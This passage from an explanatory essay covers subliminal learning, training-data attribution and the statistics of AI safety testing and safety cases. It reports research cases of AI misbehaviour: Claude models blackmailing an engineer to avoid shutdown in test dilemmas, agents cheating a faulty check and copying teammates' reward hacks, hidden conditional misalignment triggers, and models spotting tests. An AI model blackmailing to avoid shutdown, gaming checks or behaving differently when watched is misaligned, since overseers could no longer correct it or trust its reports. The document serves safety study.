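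*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler version that uses small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network has outputs that classify the digits and extra outputs with no purpose. Training the teacher network to classify digits also changes its extra outputs, because both sets of outputs share most of the network's weights. The student network is then trained to copy the teacher's extra outputs, with only random noise as input. This makes it better at recognising digits, even though its training included none.

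Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem that partly explains this. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For some input, let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

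η × JᵀJΔ

To find out how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, one multiplies it by Δ:

Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction whenever the two respond differently to an input, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and each outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training adds 0.1 to both of the teacher's weights. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on the input (3, −1), which is 0.2 higher than its own. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.06 and −0.02. This raises its output by 0.04 on the input (1, 1), which it has never seen. The teacher's output on that input rose by 0.2, so the student has acquired a fifth of the change from an unrelated example.

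In a real network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the others, so a student that starts with different weights may change in some unrelated way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

The theorem covers less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first training step, whereas real training takes many. The theorem assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights, but in the cat experiment the teacher's preference for cats comes from an instruction, so the theorem applies at best by analogy. It also doesn't show that the effect will be large enough to notice. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three open models did not pick up a trait when training adjusted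 all their weights, and plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, did not produce the effect either.

Nief and colleagues also found that subliminal learning disappears when training adjusts all the weights. It occurs with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them, but only if the correction is neither too simple nor too complex. It also depends on the instructions the model is given. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training and in 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard instruction it had seen during training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on a trait reliably. This makes deliberate misuse less worrying, but a developer who tests a model with one set of instructions and releases it with another could still miss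 a trait acquired this way.

### Using the same effect on purpose

If narrow training can make a model worse in general, it might also make one better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic after earlier tests found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

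The researchers considered whether their training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, produced it as a side effect of teaching other abilities, or left a gap in the safety training. They now think the gap was the main cause. Nearly all the safety examples had been ordinary conversations, and none showed the model using tools to carry out a task. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

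They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, with responses in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the model's ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

A very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, did just as well with a twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

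OpenAI researchers found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to a model's training a small share of conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model given the same amount of training without those conversations. Training on health conversations alone also improved a model's behaviour on other subjects. When the team then trained the new model on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine declined much less than that of a comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

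These results support the view that engineers can find useful regularities without deriving a model's behaviour from its training rules. Both teams found them by experiment, and both describe some of their main findings as surprising. They can now use the fact that advice about other people's dilemmas works better than practice on the test, but they could not have calculated it in advance.

### Tracing a behaviour to particular examples

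OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing groups of answers. Training-data attribution is meant to be more exact, and estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The simplest of several approaches in the survey by Barez and colleagues is to search the training text for passages that match the model's answer word for word. A match can show that the model has copied something, but this search would find nothing about cats in a list of numbers.

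Influence functions estimate what would happen if developers removed one example and trained the model again. Suppose that a model consists of a single number, w, which training sets to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, so w is 4. The effect of removing an example z is roughly

change in w ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

where n is the number of examples, g(z) is the slope of the error on z at the finished weight, and H measures how sharply the average error curves. If the error on each example is ½(w − z)², H is 1 and g(10) is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated change is −1.5. Retraining without the 10 would really change w by −2, from 4 to 2. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and nobody had to retrain anything. In a large model, however, H has as many rows and columns as there are weights, so researchers have to approximate it as well.

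Retraining-based methods avoid some of these approximations by training many models on random parts of the data, then using a simple formula to estimate how much each example tends to strengthen or weaken the behaviour. This takes far too much computation for a leading language model, though other methods approximate the result with less. TracIn instead uses copies of the model saved during a single training run, and adds up how much each example pushed the model towards the behaviour.

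These methods can give conflicting results even when they all work perfectly. Suppose that either of two documents, A and B, is enough to teach a model the same dangerous behaviour, and the model happened to be trained on A first.

| Question | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Which document taught the model in this run? | all | none |
| What would change if we removed only this document and retrained? | nothing | nothing |
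| How much does the document raise the chance of the trick, on average, if each document has an even chance of being included? | 50 points | 50 points |

A developer who asked the first question might delete A and find that the next model learned the trick from B, while one who asked the second might conclude that neither document mattered. Biderman and colleagues make a related point about the order of the data. Examples that come late in training affect a model more, so estimating what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained is different from estimating how much each example affected a particular finished model. They complain that researchers often confuse the two.

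Engineers can also find text that resembles a behaviour without finding its cause. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied features that cause emergent misalignment in four open models. Strengthening one of these features in an aligned model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The team then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated such features most, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written wording seems to matter, and a search by subject would miss that. The developers haven't published the models'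 real training data, so the team had to use other web text instead, which limits the result.

Attribution methods also cannot trace a behaviour to examples that were missing from training. Kutasov and colleagues blamed Claude's behaviour mainly on missing examples of this kind in its safety training.

### What an untraced behaviour can cost

A developer who doesn't know the cause of a behaviour can still train the model not to show it, but the training may only hide the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code cut their insecure-code model's misalignment score almost to zero. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried a similar remedy with up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Their models also passed the standard tests, but still gave malicious answers when asked to respond in the form of computer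 code.

Diluting the bad examples with good ones had the same weakness. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions but to 25% of the same questions in the coding format. In another experiment, the team trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, a model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time for a user who was bored on a fishing trip. Someone who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to try a question about fishing.

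Biderman and colleagues give an older example from image generation. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men in response to words like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. This made the pictures more varied but did not remove the model's bias.

When engineers haven't traced a behaviour to its cause, it can also carry over into later models. GPT-5.5 learned from examples full of goblins because OpenAI hadn't yet found their source, and models trained on its answers could have picked up the habit too. A developer can filter out the word "goblin", but nobody would know what to filter if a more harmful trait spread through data that looked innocent, as in subliminal learning. That effect is fragile, which makes this less likely, but companies do train models on other models' outputs, and the teacher and student models may well share a starting point.

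Developers may also underestimate how far a problem extends. OpenAI first looked into two words and later found that the problem involved a whole family of creatures. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Developers who know that a particular reward caused a fault can check everything else the reward affected, but without that knowledge they can check only for the faults they think of.

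Finally, it becomes harder to decide who should have done what. Kim wants lawyers to look to the many people whose choices shaped a system, but that can be difficult. With the flattering update, several teams may each have made a change that looked beneficial, and the harm may have come from the combination. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the release, which was fairly easy to assign because one company had made all the changes. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a hospital fine-tuned a model it had bought on records that contained mistakes, and the model then began giving patients cruel advice. The hospital couldn't inspect the original training in which the model learned to imitate cruel characters, and the developer would never have seen the records.

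## How much safety testing can show without an explanation

A hospital with no access to a model's training records can still test the model by asking it questions and checking its answers. If nobody can explain the model from its weights either, these tests are the main evidence about whether it is safe. Testers can't try every possible prompt, but a random sample of conversations can reveal a good deal about the rest, just as a poll can reveal the views of voters who weren't interviewed.

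### The rule of three

Suppose testers pick n conversations at random from those that people have with a chatbot, and none of them ends in harm. Let p be the true share of conversations that end in harm. The probability that all n turn out clean is

(1 − p)^n

This falls as p rises. Once it drops below 5%, a clean result would have been so unlikely that the testers can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. To find the boundary, they solve

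(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback write in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is very accurate when n is large.

| Clean tests | Highest rate of harm they leave open | Harmful conversations a day at that rate, with a million uses |
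|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero. Showing that fewer than one conversation in a million ends in serious harm would take three million clean conversations. An expert who spent a minute checking each one would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A program could check them faster, but if it always missed one kind of harm, no number of tests would reveal that harm.

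The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts, which makes sampling practical. But the formula holds only if the testers pick each conversation independently, from the same mix of conversations that people will have in future.

### Why testing alone cannot certify an aircraft

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

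They ask what we should conclude from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that we start with no idea of what the rate is. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a month without failing has a 50% chance of running for another month without failing, but only about an 8% chance of running for another year. Engineers would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had a 50% chance of lasting another billion. Even a thousand copies running at once would take 114 years. A chatbot's developer can gather evidence faster because the public can send a billion prompts in a day, but only after the chatbot is released.

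Fixing the faults that tests uncover helps less and less. In one military-style command and control system, the average running time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to find the common faults early and leave the rare ones. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tests a program passed before the repair become weaker evidence of its reliability. This is a bigger worry for a language model, since retraining it to remove one fault can change its answers on unrelated subjects.

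Engineers can be confident of extremely high reliability only if they have strong reasons beyond the test results. The maker's track record is a weak reason. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good products out of ten, there is still an 8% chance that the eleventh will fall short. A bridge builder can test a bridge with far more weight than it will ever carry, but software usually has no equivalent test, because it tends to fail on odd combinations of events that nobody thought to try.

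In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They also complain that readers credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, when they had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

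### Tracing code to requirements

Aviation authorities deal with the problem partly by asking how the software was built. Their main standard, DO-178C, requires a documented link, called a trace, between each stage of development and the next. Jama Software's *live traceability for airborne systems development* explains that engineers trace system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements, and then to source code and tests. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that low-level requirements should be detailed enough to write code directly from them. NASA's *SWE-052* requires tracing in both directions for the agency's more critical software.

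For example, suppose a system must warn pilots who fly below 500 feet with the wheels up. The low-level requirement might be to switch the warning on whenever the altitude is under 500 feet and the wheels are not down. One line of code does this, and one test checks it by setting the altitude to 499 feet with the wheels up. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the line of code, or the line back to the requirement. If a line has no requirement, the reviewer can ask why it is there.

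Developers could trace a language model's training program in this way, but not the weights it produces, because nobody wrote a requirement for any particular weight. OpenAI also had no requirement for goblins. The last step in tracing a chatbot's behaviour, from the requirements to whatever carries them out, is therefore missing. Explaining the behaviour from the weights would supply part of that step.

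Traceability does not guarantee a low failure rate either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation standard that offers no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability, because the available ones did not give trustworthy results. In Littlewood and Strigini's critical summary of the official position, regulators demand a very low failure rate, but since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Nearly twenty years later, the two researchers still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help.

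### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the absence of failures. Testers can learn more by estimating the chance that each prompt gets a harmful answer. Because a chatbot's answers vary, a prompt that it refuses on the first attempt might get a harmful answer on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. The paper estimates p by running the prompt many times or, with less computation, by using the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

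Much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest p. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include one about as bad as the worst in a thousand, but not one as bad as the worst in a million. To estimate the missing ones, the team converts each p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The mathematics of extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, the share scoring above ψ follows a simple rule:

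log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line, and the team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst prompt in n corresponds to a share of 1/n, so its forecast score is

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Undoing the conversion gives its p. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4, the exponent has halved, and the forecast is that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase.

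| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 32% |

Someone who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average miss across all their settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, and only 34% of the forecasts were too low. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or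 avoiding shutdown. Its forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by about five percentage points on average.

Small risks can also add up when no single prompt is especially likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that users don't change their approach after a refusal, but many people who want a harmful answer will change their approach. The test must also be large enough that the line can be extrapolated from its ten worst prompts. The team checked the method only up to about a thousandfold increase in prompts, while going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. The straight line is an empirical law, so it isn't guaranteed to continue.

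### Passing once and passing every time

Testers often run a prompt once and record whether the model passed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how much this can miss. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. They ran each question six times on 18 models, then calculated how often a model would get a whole group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

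The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups. The last column of this table shows what would have happened if every answer had the same, independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
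| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. About half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Running one prompt sixteen times is therefore weaker evidence than running sixteen different prompts, and applying the rule of three to the repeated runs would exaggerate what they show.

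A model can answer one question correctly and still fail a nearly identical one. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed only one of them. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version, which accounted for 78 failed runs. The other three versions accounted for 11 in total.

These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. People also made mistakes, averaging 91% on the original question in each group. But the same arithmetic applies to an agent that must complete many steps without a mistake, and its average score on single steps will make it look safer than it is.

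### When conditions change

All this assumes that future use resembles the tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that when it doesn't, even unlimited testing may not be enough. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and aims for as many recoveries as possible. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. There might, for instance, be five equally common kinds of patient, whom nobody can tell apart in advance.

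| Kind of patient | Blood pressure under control? | Recovers with A? | Recovers with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

B helps three patients in five and A helps two, so the system recommends B. Suppose the hospital has watched so many patients that it knows these rates exactly. It then starts giving everyone a second drug that brings blood pressure under control. Kinds 2, 3 and 5 are now in a condition that the hospital has never seen them in, and the system's choice depends on what its internal model predicts for them. At least two internal models fit everything the hospital has observed:

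| | Recover with A and the new drug | Recover with B and the new drug | System recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal model | 1 in 5 (kind 4) | 4 in 5 (all but kind 2) | B |
| Second internal model | 4 in 5 (all but kind 1) | 2 in 5 (kinds 1 and 4) | A |

No amount of testing without the second drug could distinguish these two models. An engineer who could read the system's internal model from its weights would know which one it used.

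Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Patients of kinds 1 and 4 already had their blood pressure under control, and both kinds recovered with B, so B must help at least 40% of patients and might help all of them. By the same reasoning, A must help between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the hospital can't rule out either choice. Tests are more informative when the new condition was already common in them. Suppose 90% of patients already had controlled blood pressure, and the patients in that group who recovered with B made up 80% of all patients, while those who recovered with A made up 20%. B would then have to help at least 80% of patients and A at most 30%, so the system would certainly recommend B.

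Bellot and colleagues give an exact rule for when observers can rule out a choice in this way. They also prove that if the system learns that something has changed, but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour doesn't let observers rule out any choice. Their results assume that the system has learned its original conditions accurately and always picks the best option according to its own model. Loosening these assumptions generally makes the system harder to predict, while observing it in several different environments makes it easier.

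Even an ordinary change in conditions, such as working in a team, can change how an AI agent behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic check wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty check, which its instructions forbade. Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. The rate was 94% when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% when they could see only honest work.

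The model's weights were the same throughout, so a tester who studied these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated the risk. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating would start in real use. But it took very little to prompt it. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence and with no teammates' work to see, 4 of 68 did.

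Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests, which would cover one condition that people now know about. The experiments also show that testing can uncover causes without anyone reading the weights. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it as accepted, which suggests that they treated acceptance partly as permission. But someone had to suspect that the label mattered before testing it.

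Some models can also recognise when somebody is testing them, so their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

### Safety cases

Because no single test settles the matter, developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Shah and colleagues define this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe. Google DeepMind's approach allows for two kinds of safety case against misuse. One argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, and for a weapon it might go like this:

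1. To give serious help with the weapon, a model would need certain abilities.
2. A chosen set of tasks measures those abilities.
3. The model scores below a threshold on those tasks.
4. So the model cannot give serious help.

Test results support only the third step. The first two depend on experts' understanding of how someone would build the weapon and where a model could help. A score can also be low because the testers didn't find the best way to use the model.

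If the model does have dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough. These include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and restricting who can use it. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to get past them. Real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team, so Google DeepMind would give the team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The results show how hard it is to reach the dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to relate this to the overall risk.

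Several layers of protection are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they fail together. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good the evidence of its reliability. Plants that needed more safety than that had to add separate mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that such layers fail independently. Even when separate teams write two versions of a program, both versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

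Suppose that 1% of prompts are difficult, and that a model and its monitor each fail on half of these and on no others. Each then fails on 0.5% of all prompts. If their failures were independent across all prompts, both would fail together on 0.0025% of them. But if their failures are independent only within the difficult prompts, both fail together on a quarter of those, which is 0.25% of all prompts, or a hundred times as many.

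A safety case also needs to allow for doubt about its own assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious method, which is to treat the system as certain to fail whenever an assumption is false. Suppose tests show that a model will cause a disaster during the next year with a probability of at most one in a million, provided that future use resembles the tests. If there is a 1% chance that it won't, the cautious estimate is

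0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

or about one in a hundred. Running a thousand times as many tests of the same kind would hardly change this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Evidence that reduced the doubt to 0.1% would improve the estimate about tenfold.

An explanation of a model's behaviour could provide evidence about untested requests, for example by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests for a reason that also applies to them. Explanations currently have a smaller role. Shah and colleagues list interpretability among the techniques that can make other safeguards more effective, and neither of their safety cases against misuse requires an explanation of how the weights produce the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that red-teaming and other measures based on behaviour can't be relied on if a model only pretends to share its developers'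 aims. A safety case for such a model would need some evidence about its internal workings.
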